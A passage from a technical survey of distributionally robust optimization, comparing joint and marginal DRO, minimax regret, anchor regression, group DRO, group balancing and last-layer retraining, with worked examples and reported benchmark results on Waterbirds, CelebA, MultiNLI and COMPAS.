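| Group B loss | 10.24 | 9 | 6.25 |

If only the mix can change, guarding against unlucky outcomes as well leaves group B with a loss of 9 instead of 6.25.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, call the two approaches joint and marginal DRO. Joint DRO in its basic form is CVaR on whole records. Marginal DRO considers only subpopulations defined by their inputs, again with at least a fraction $a$ of the data, and keeps $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. Their dual forms differ in where the average over outcomes stands:

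$$\text{joint: } \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \tfrac1a\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big]\Big\} \qquad \text{marginal: } \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \tfrac1a\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] - \eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

The marginal form first averages the loss over the outcomes at each input, so low losses offset high ones. Its value is therefore never higher than the joint value. At a prediction of 1.5, the joint value is 12.25 and the marginal value is 6.25.

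The user can also let only some of the inputs shift, such as where a photograph was taken, by treating the other inputs as part of the outcome.

### Estimating the expected loss at each input

The expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$ is unknown and has to be estimated. If $m$ annotators label each of $n$ inputs, one can average the losses over the labels, and Duchi and colleagues prove that the error in the worst-case risk is then of order $1/\sqrt{\min(m, n)}$. But a clinic observes only one outcome per patient. With such data, an adversary that can weight each input freely can still single out the records whose losses are high by chance, which leads back to joint DRO.

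Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes only gradually as the input changes, so that neighbouring records are informative about each other. Their preferred estimator minimises, apart from a small floor on one term,

$$\eta + \frac1a\left\{\Big(\frac1n \sum_i \Big(\ell_i - \frac1n\sum_j (B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\Big)^{1/2} + \frac{c}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \|x_i - x_j\|\, B_{ij}\right\}$$

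over the model, the threshold $\eta$ and the numbers $B_{ij} \ge 0$. Each $B_{ij}$ is an amount of loss that moves from record $i$ to record $j$, at a price $c$ per unit of distance between their inputs. An unlucky record among well-predicted neighbours can spread its loss cheaply until little remains above the threshold. If the model does badly on a whole neighbourhood, the loss has to travel further and most of it stays. In the example, all eight members of group A have the same input, so moving loss between them is free. At a prediction of 1.5, their losses of 12.25 and 0.25 even out to 6.25.

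With no penalty for moving loss between examples, all losses even out and the method is ERM. With a very large penalty, no loss moves and the method is a form of joint DRO. Squaring the excess losses makes the objective an upper bound on the marginal CVaR. The bound is more cautious than necessary, but it worked better than the alternatives in simulations.

The theory requires that the data and losses are bounded, and that the losses and expected losses change at a limited rate. With $d$ inputs, the error relative to the best value of the upper bound is of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, so halving the error with ten inputs would take about 2,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues also show that the estimate becomes a valid upper limit on the worst-case loss at the faster rate of $n^{-1/4}$, and they suspect that the slower rate is too pessimistic in practice. The method is also computationally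 demanding, because 10,000 records give 100 million numbers $B_{ij}$.

Assuming that $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed is reasonable if annotators label the inputs by looking at them. The assumption is harder to defend when predicting reoffending, where unrecorded income or location may affect the outcome and differ between groups. Duchi and colleagues allow for this with a limit $\delta$ on how much such a hidden variable can change the expected loss at any input. As $\delta$ grows, the method approaches joint DRO. Joint DRO is therefore the natural choice when there is no information about how much $P(y \mid x)$ may change, but it is needlessly cautious if $P(y \mid x)$ is known to stay fixed.

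### Marginal DRO on words, wine and reoffending

In simulations with up to 50 inputs, marginal DRO had lower losses on the worst 5 per cent of the population than ERM and joint DRO did once there were more than 1,000 records. Duchi and colleagues then tested it on real data.

One task was to predict how similar people find two words, on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirteen people had rated each pair, so their average rating could serve as the correct answer. All the methods had low average errors. On the hardest 5 per cent of pairs, ERM did little better than random guessing. Joint DRO's error on those pairs was nearly half lower than ERM's, and marginal DRO's was lower still.

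In a second test, models trained to predict the quality of red wines were applied to white ones. Marginal DRO did best on white wines overall and on their hardest subgroups, for values of $c$ ranging from 0.1 to 300. The theory does not explain this result, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones and their chemistry may affect quality differently.

The third test used COMPAS, the reoffending data on which Zhai and colleagues had found DRO unstable. Duchi and colleagues split the test cases into two groups in seven ways, for example by sex, and measured the error rate of whichever group did worse. ERM's error rates ranged from 37.5 to 44.6 per cent. The version of joint DRO closest to CVaR raised them by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Marginal DRO, at its better setting, lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and made no clear difference on the seventh, which separated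 young people from the rest.

Marginal DRO improved on ERM without removing any records. This fits the view that DRO failed on this data set because of unpredictable outcomes as well as the outliers that Zhai and colleagues blamed.

### Loss or regret

Averaging over outcomes removes the unlucky records, but a problem remains when some groups are noisier than others. Suppose outcomes in group A are 3 or $-3$ with equal probability, outcomes in group B are always 2, and the model predicts one number $\theta$ for both groups. Group A's expected loss is $\theta^2 + 9$, and no prediction can bring it below 9. Group B's is $(2-\theta)^2$.

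Minimising the higher of the two losses gives a prediction of 0, because group A has the higher loss at every prediction above $-1.25$. Group B does not affect the result, and its loss is 4.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing each loss with the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on the same distribution:

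$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta', z)]\Big\}$$

The difference is the excess loss under $Q$, also called regret. Subtracting group A's unavoidable loss of 9 leaves regrets of $\theta^2$ and $(2-\theta)^2$, which are equal when the prediction $\theta$ is 1.

| Prediction | Group A loss | Group B loss | Group A regret | Group B regret |
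|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Moving from 0 to 1 costs group A one unit and saves group B three.

Regret is also easier to estimate. Two models evaluated on the same records face the same noise, and subtracting their losses cancels much of it. For squared loss and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the sampling error in the worst regret is of order $B/n$ if the best achievable regret is zero, where $B$ is the largest weight that any deployment distribution gives to a record. Under the same conditions, they construct a problem in which DRO's worst-case loss approaches its minimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

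Their algorithm takes a finite list of possible deployment distributions and first trains the best model for each one. It then repeatedly trains on a mixture of the distributions, giving more weight to those on which the current model has high regret. It returns an average of the models from all rounds. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the list, so the method suits a few well-defined scenarios better than a large ambiguity set.

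Another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows that minimax regret can also lead to a poor choice of model. The entries below are the losses of three models, where 0.51 stands for a value just above 0.5.

| Model | Loss on the first distribution | Loss on the second | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second model, although the third is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second distribution. DRO selects the third. If the first model is removed from the list, minimax regret also selects the third. The first model therefore changes the decision even though neither method would choose it, because regret on the first distribution is measured against its loss. This cannot happen with worst-case loss, because a model's worst-case loss does not depend on which other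 models are on the list.

Whether a loss is unavoidable also depends on the model's inputs. If the clinic recorded a blood test that separated group A's outcomes of 3 from those of $-3$, the group's loss of 9 could fall to zero. At a prediction of 0, group A has zero regret but by far the highest loss, so someone who looked only at regret could overlook the group that most needs better data.

Some would also defend predicting 0 on ethical grounds. Patients bear the whole loss, whether or not a better model could have prevented it, and one may think the worst-off group should have priority even if others lose more than it gains. For a designer who doesn't hold that view, regret is usually a better guide than loss for choosing parameters when noise differs between groups, because no parameters can remove the noise. But whether a model is good enough to use for a group at all depends on the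 loss itself.

### Inputs outside the training data

Importance weighting, marginal DRO and minimax regret all work by reweighting the training distribution, so they cannot give weight to inputs that never occur in it. A well-specified model can still make predictions at those inputs. If outcomes follow a line through the origin, records at an input of 1 determine the slope and hence the prediction at an input of 3. The formula from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* covers this case because it does not require a bounded density ratio. The trace in the formula is the average squared input in deployment divided by the average squared input in training. Here it is 9, so the same accuracy takes nine times as many records as it would without the shift.

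But the records at an input of 1 cannot show whether the line continues to 3. Suppose a group C that was absent from training arrives at the clinic. Its outcomes are all 0 in one world and all 4 in another. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any method makes the same prediction in both, and its squared loss is at least 4 in one of them. If the outcomes could be arbitrarily far apart, the loss could be arbitrarily large. Useful protection therefore requires some knowledge of the shift. Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" for this kind of problem.

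### Known averages

Sometimes the user knows a few averages of the deployment distribution, such as the average age in the new town. Many distributions have the right average. Sutter and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the training distribution, which has weights of the form

$$q_i \propto e^{-\nu^\top \psi(z_i)}$$

where $\psi(z)$ lists the quantities with known averages and the numbers $\nu$ make the averages come out right. Suppose the clinic's files contain equal numbers of patients aged 40, 60 and 80, and the average age in the new town is 70. The shares become 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 per cent, so each step of 20 years multiplies the weight by about 2.3.

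The method then applies DRO to a KL-type ball around this distribution, restricted to distributions with the known averages. With a fixed radius $r$, the probability that the model's true loss exceeds the reported worst case falls roughly like $e^{-rn}$. This guarantee assumes that the deployment distribution is the one the method selected. A town where 25 per cent of patients are aged 40 and 75 per cent are aged 80 also has an average patient age of 70, but the guarantee does not cover it unless the ball happens to be large enough.

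Sutter and colleagues tested the method on data from 303 patients, some of whom had heart disease. They trained on only 20, drawn from the oldest fifth of the men, and assumed they knew the averages over all 303 almost exactly. At some radii, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on all 303. But the known averages included the proportion of patients with heart disease, which a clinic opening in a new town may not know. On simulated data, the method did about as well as importance weighting with the exact density ratio, and its results varied less.

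### Shifts like those already seen

Training data often come from several environments, such as hospitals or regions, and the differences between them suggest how future environments may differ. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, uses these differences to decide which shifts to guard against. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, explains it by splitting the expected squared loss in environment $e$ into two parts:

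$$\mathbb{E}[(y - \theta^\top x)^2 \mid e] = \mu_e(\theta)^2 + \sigma_e^2(\theta)$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average prediction error in the environment and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors around that average. A shift between environments appears in the first part and noise in the second. With $w_e$ as each environment's share of the data, anchor regression minimises

$$\sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(\theta) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\, \mu_e(\theta)^2$$

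At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises average errors more heavily, but not noise.

The guarantee assumes that each environment adds fixed amounts to the inputs, the outcome or hidden variables, and that the linear relations between them stay the same. The objective then equals the worst expected loss over an ellipsoid of possible shifts, which has the same shape as the training shifts. Its size scales with $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so $\gamma = 4$ covers shifts twice as large as $\gamma = 1$. These shifts can move the inputs outside the training data, and can change $P(y \mid x)$ by moving a hidden variable.

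An ellipsoid is a poor fit if large shifts are rare. In one of Londschien's examples, 90 per cent of the data comes from environments that shift the first input by 1 in either direction, and 10 per cent from environments that shift the second input by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs. Covering a shift of 3 in the second input takes $\gamma = 10$, because $3^2 = 10 \times 0.9$. But the ellipsoid then also covers shifts of 3 in the first input, which never moved by more than 1. This makes the model less accurate in the common environments.

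Londschien replaces the average of the squared errors $\mu_e^2$ with their CVaR. At a CVaR level of 10 per cent, $\gamma = 1$ is enough to cover the rare shifts. At a low enough level, the method covers every training shift and all shifts between them, without extending equally far in all directions.

In the example of unequal noise, where group A makes up 80 per cent of the data, the noise term does not depend on the prediction $\theta$, and the squared average errors are $\theta^2$ and $(2-\theta)^2$. Ordinary anchor regression predicts 0.4. The CVaR version at 20 per cent predicts 1, as does minimax regret. The CVaR version and minimax regret can differ when the inputs are noisier in some environments, because the variance of the errors then depends on the coefficients.

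The guarantee uses the average noise across environments, so the loss in an unusually noisy one can exceed the guaranteed worst case. A lower CVaR level also makes the estimate more variable. If the shifts have an elliptical distribution, ordinary anchor regression can achieve the same expected loss with less variance.

Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The training data were six million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering the CVaR level and $\gamma$ together reduced the average loss in the worst tenth of zones while the overall average stayed about the same. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the guarantee covers only the linear ones. The method also requires each training record to be labelled with its environment.

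## Training for the worst-off group

Londschien's method uses environment labels to work out which shifts are plausible. Group DRO uses such labels more simply, by minimising the loss of the group on which the model does worst. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the $m$ groups' distributions:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \;\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

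The groups' shares can change without limit, but the distribution within each group stays fixed. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight. The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

Training for the worst-off group does not require choosing a radius, but someone has to choose the groups and label each training record with its group. The model does not need these labels in deployment.

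In the running example, group DRO predicts 2, where group A's loss $\theta^2$ equals group B's loss $(4-\theta)^2$. CVaR at 20 per cent gives the same prediction. The two methods differ when outcomes vary within a group. In the earlier example where half of group A's outcomes are 2 and half are $-2$, CVaR predicts 1, while group DRO predicts 1.5, the same as CVaR on inputs only.

### How the group weights change

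Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that adjusts the group weights and the model together. Each step has three parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random and draw a record from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that record, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
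3. Move the model's parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose the prediction is 0.8, each group has weight 0.5, and both step sizes are 0.1. If the algorithm draws a 4 from group B, the loss is 10.24 and the multiplier is $e^{1.024} \approx 2.78$. Group B's weight rises to $1.39/(1.39 + 0.5) \approx 0.74$. The gradient is $-6.4$, so the prediction moves to $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.74 \times 6.4 \approx 1.27$. If it draws a 0 from group A instead, the loss is 0.64, group A's weight rises to 0.52, and the prediction falls to 0.72. Group B therefore gains weight until the prediction is close to 2, where the two losses are equal.

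An earlier algorithm trained at each step on only the group with the worst average loss, an approach Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the average of their own algorithm's parameters over $T$ steps has a worst-group loss within order $m/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum, up to a logarithmic factor. Their algorithm takes less than 5 per cent longer to train than ERM for the same number of passes through the data.

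### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets in which an irrelevant attribute is correlated with the correct label. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds are on land. A classifier can therefore label most training images correctly from the background alone, but it will then fail on the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images.

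Each group is one combination of label and attribute. In CelebA, the task is again to recognise blond hair, and the irrelevant attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a word such as "never". Such words are more common in contradictions, so the smallest group consists of the pairs in which the implied sentence contains one, which number 1,521 out of 206,175.

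All the networks were pretrained on other images or text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, to convergence | 60.0 (97.3) | 41.1 (94.8) | 65.7 (82.5) |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 (97.4) | 41.1 (94.7) | 66.4 (82.0) |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7 (93.8) | 25.0 (94.6) | 66.0 (82.8) |
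| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 (93.2) | 88.3 (91.8) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| ERM, best settings | 63.7 (97.0) | 47.8 (94.9) | 66.4 (82.8) |
| Group DRO, best settings | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |

When training ran to convergence, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. Both methods classified nearly every training example in every group correctly, so neither objective had much training loss left to reduce.

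Stopping early, after one epoch for images and three for sentences, keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, as does a strong penalty on the size of the parameters. On Waterbirds, the penalty had to be 10,000 times its usual strength. With that penalty, ERM classified only 36 per cent of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 98 per cent for group DRO. Because the network could no longer fit every image, the objective determined which errors it made. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and the gain came from early stopping.

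The early-stopping rows exaggerate the benefit of group DRO because early stopping made ERM much worse on both image data sets. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and they still show gains of 11 to 41 points, with a loss of one to four points in average accuracy.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498, so training still favours the small group after its loss has fallen to the level of the others. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA.

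### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to give every group the same total weight and train normally. In the running example, this moves the prediction to 2, as group DRO does. But if group A's outcomes are 2 and $-2$, balancing still predicts 2, which leaves group A with a loss of 8 and group B with 4. Group DRO predicts 1.5, which equalises the losses. ERM would give the same prediction if group B's share were 37.5 per cent.

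Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights always reproduces the group DRO model, though finding those weights amounts to solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, one model has a loss of at most 0.6 on both points, but training with any weighting of the points produces a model with a loss of 1 on one of them.

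In their experiments, balancing had a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA, somewhat lower than group DRO's. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 per cent, which was worse than ERM.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider search of 50 combinations of settings for each method and data set. They also tested subsampling, which discards records at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. The fourth data set is the collection of online comments. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

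| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal weight for each class | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Equal weight for each group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling the groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On three of the four data sets, the differences between group DRO and group balancing could have been due to chance. Subsampling used only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, yet it had the highest accuracy on that data set, and each epoch took about an eighth as long as with group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data.

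MultiNLI is the exception, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there because only about 7 per cent of the sentence pairs, by their counts, contain a negation word. A model already has to learn other clues to do well on the rest. Subsampling removes 96 per cent of the data to eliminate a mild correlation, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights according to the losses.

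ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA also rose, from 47.8 per cent in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison to 79.7 per cent. The wider search probably explains the difference, so part of group DRO's original advantage came from comparing it with a weakly tuned baseline.

Restricting the search to weakly regularised models lowered the average over the four data sets by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12.0 for equal group weights and only 1.5 for subsampling. Zhai is more pessimistic about reweighting in general, concluding that it usually does not work as expected under shift.

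### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a grey background. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on the ordinary images and 93.7 per cent on the grey ones. When the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent.

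This suggests that the fault is mostly in the last layer, which combines the features the rest of the network extracts. Kirichenko and colleagues keep those features, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small data set with equal numbers from each group. They take this set from the validation data because reusing training images works less well. The table again gives worst-group accuracies, and the group DRO figures for the first three data sets come from Sagawa and colleagues.

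| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

The method needs group labels for the validation data but not for the training data, and it has one setting to tune. Retraining the last layer takes only minutes, even on more than a million images.

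Retraining only the last layer can't recover what the network never learned or has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and made the digit match the correct label in every training image. The network then learned much less about the vehicles. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain on features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard data sets.

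Recent comparisons have not settled whether group DRO or last-layer retraining is better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally made stronger corrections, probably because it can change the whole network, but took longer to train. On one artificial data set, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about half, while accuracy on the majority groups fell. *SAGE* (2026) reports last-layer retraining ahead on Waterbirds, by 92.9 to 89.9 per cent, and group DRO slightly ahead on CelebA. Its figures for last-layer retraining on these two data sets are the same as those from 2022, so the results are only partly new evidence.

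### Choosing a model without group labels

In nearly all the results so far, researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect of selecting by average accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over their four data sets.

| Method | Selected with group labels | Selected by average accuracy |
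|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Equal weight for each class | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Equal weight for each group | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling the groups | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM scores 73.5 per cent when group labels are used for model selection, while group DRO scores 65.6 per cent when they are used only for training. If a clinic can label only a few hundred records by group, it should probably put them in the validation set or use them to retrain the last layer.

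Just Train Twice does not need group labels in the training data. It trains a model briefly by ERM, then trains a second model with extra copies of the records the first one got wrong, on the assumption that these come mostly from neglected groups. *SAGE* lists the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on CelebA as 81.1 per cent when the validation data have group labels and 40.6 per cent when they do not. The average accuracy is 88.0 per cent in both cases, so it does not reveal the difference.

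Some of the published results also depend on unusually favourable validation data. The Waterbirds validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues chose this balance for stability, and warn that model selection would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. A validation set that skewed would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so misclassifying one more of them would lower the group's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

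Later work has not removed this dependence. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses the same search for all methods, but still selects every model by worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) instead tunes its method on groups inferred from the data. This avoids needing true group labels, but works well only if the inferred groups closely match the ones that matter.

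### When the groups are wrong

Group labels do not have to be exact. In the running example, suppose the two groups only roughly separate the 0s from the 4s. Group DRO still predicts 2 as long as 4s make up at least half of one group, because the equal mixture of 0s and 4s is then in the ambiguity set. If the groups are instead two clinics, each with four 0s and one 4, every mixture of them is 20 per cent 4s. Group DRO then predicts 0.8, as ERM does, and the loss on the 4s stays at 10.24.

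Sagawa and colleagues tested inexact labels on CelebA by replacing gender with whether the person wears lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct attribute and 37.8 per cent for ERM. However, lipstick was a good substitute because it is closely related to gender in these photographs.

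*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, a 2021 method for cases where the group labels miss the real division. It reweights individual records within each group as well as the groups themselves. This can give more weight to a neglected minority inside a coarse group, but it also brings back the adversary that upweights unlucky or misrecorded cases.

If group labels are missing altogether, one can try to infer them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method called GIC, which trains a classifier to predict the irrelevant attribute, using a second data set in which the groups have different proportions. Group DRO can then use the inferred groups.

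Like the other reweighting methods, group DRO cannot give more weight to a group that is absent from the training data, however accurate the labels are. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), CVaR's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1 per cent on the usual Waterbirds data to 58.0 per cent when the training data lacked the minority groups.

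The data within a group can also change. The two 4s might become 5s, or the waterbirds on land might belong to different species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) allows for shifts within groups as well as between them, and tests this on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA altered so that the distribution within the minority group shifts.

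### A few bad records in a small group

Under group DRO, an error does more harm in a small group than in a large one. If a clerk records one of group A's 0s as 20, group A has the higher loss at any sensible prediction. Group B then has no influence on the result, and the prediction rises from 2 to 2.5, the mean of group A's records. If the clerk instead records one of group B's 4s as 20, the prediction rises from 2 to 8.67. ERM predicts 2.8 in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

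Even without errors in its data, a group can also dominate training because its outcomes are harder to predict. Regret may then be a better objective than loss.

Random variation in the loss estimates during training can have a similar effect. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied group weights to mathematics problems. The success rate on the worst group rose from 33.9 to 37.7 per cent, but the weights became concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that smoothed the estimates with a running average spread the weights over about 24 groups and reached 39.6 per cent.

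Another option is to limit how far the weights can move from equality. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) has a setting for this limit, and a validation set with group labels can help choose it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* also describes a method for wrong class labels, which corrects each label by comparing the record with its nearest neighbours, then retrains the last layer. This could fix isolated errors, but it might also relabel records from a rare group if their nearest neighbours mostly belong to a common one.

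### When poorly served users leave

All of these methods treat the groups' sizes as given. Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain on data from their own users, where a badly served group can shrink. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's expected loss, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

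In one of their examples, every user in the first group has an outcome of $-1$ and every user in the second has an outcome of 1. The model predicts a single number for everyone under squared loss, and the fraction of each group that stays is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the groups are equally large, ERM predicts 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and about 37 per cent of each group stays.

This balance is unstable. If the first group gains a few users, the mean moves towards $-1$, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's. When the gap in size between the groups is small, each round multiplies it by $3/e \approx 1.10$. If the model always predicted 0, the factor would be $1/e \approx 0.37$, so the gap would close. DRO predicts 0 if its ambiguity set contains the equal mixture of the two groups.

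Hashimoto and colleagues use the chi-squared ball described earlier, which needs a lower bound on the size of the smallest group but no group labels. They prove that if the worst-case risk stays below a certain level in every round, no group's share falls below that bound. The level depends on how users respond to losses, so the condition is hard to check in practice. In a simulation with two initially equal groups, ERM lost accuracy on one of them after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept its accuracy at about 80 per cent.

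Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. Paid participants retyped tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the African-American tweets, DRO raised the median rating from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent, but it slightly lowered both figures for the Standard-American tweets. The participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

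Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using DRO for decisions about loans or criminal justice, because the high-loss minority it protects may not be the one that has suffered discrimination. They also warn that an adversary can create records that look like they come from a poorly served minority, an open problem that DORO was later meant to solve.

### Using unlabelled inputs from the new site

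Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, narrow the ambiguity set by using inputs from the new site, where the outcomes are not yet known. Their method, conditional group DRO, fixes the inputs at the new site's distribution and mixes only the relations between input and output from the $L$ existing sources:

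$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\gamma} \; \sum_{l=1}^{L} \gamma_l \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{test}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_l(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\ell(\theta, x, y)]$$

The weights $\gamma_l$ are non-negative and add up to 1. If every source has the same inputs as the new site, this is ordinary group DRO.

Suppose young patients have an outcome of 0 at two existing clinics, while old patients have an outcome of 4 at the first and 2 at the second. Old patients make up 20 per cent of the first clinic, half of the second and 80 per cent of the new site. A model that predicts one number for everyone always has a higher loss at the first clinic, so group DRO minimises that clinic's loss and predicts 0.8. At the new site, its loss could be as high as 8.32. Conditional group DRO compares the two clinics' relations between age and outcome on the new site's patients. It predicts 3, with a loss of 2.6 whichever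 relation holds.

The guarantee requires the new site's relation to be a mixture of the old sites' relations, with the same weights at every input. It would not cover old patients with an outcome of 6, or a site that mostly resembles the first clinic for some ages and the second for others.

The method must also estimate how each source's patients would fare if they had the new site's mix of inputs. Guo and colleagues combine a model of outcomes with an estimate of the density ratio, so modest errors in these estimates have little effect on the result. They assume that unlabelled records from the new site greatly outnumber the labelled ones from the sources.

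In a simulation with two sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and ERM for every mix of the sources. But conditional group DRO minimises this risk, so the comparison favoured it. A stronger test would measure the loss at a real new site once its outcomes are known.

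## When worst-case training returns the ordinary classifier

Group DRO can change a classifier because its adversary has to reweight whole groups. An adversary that can reweight each record separately has more freedom, but training against it may give the same classifier as ERM, or a worse one. This can happen with a model of any size, because worst-case error depends only on average error. It can also happen with models large enough to fit every training record, because training may reach the same solution regardless of how the records are weighted.

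### Worst-case error follows average error

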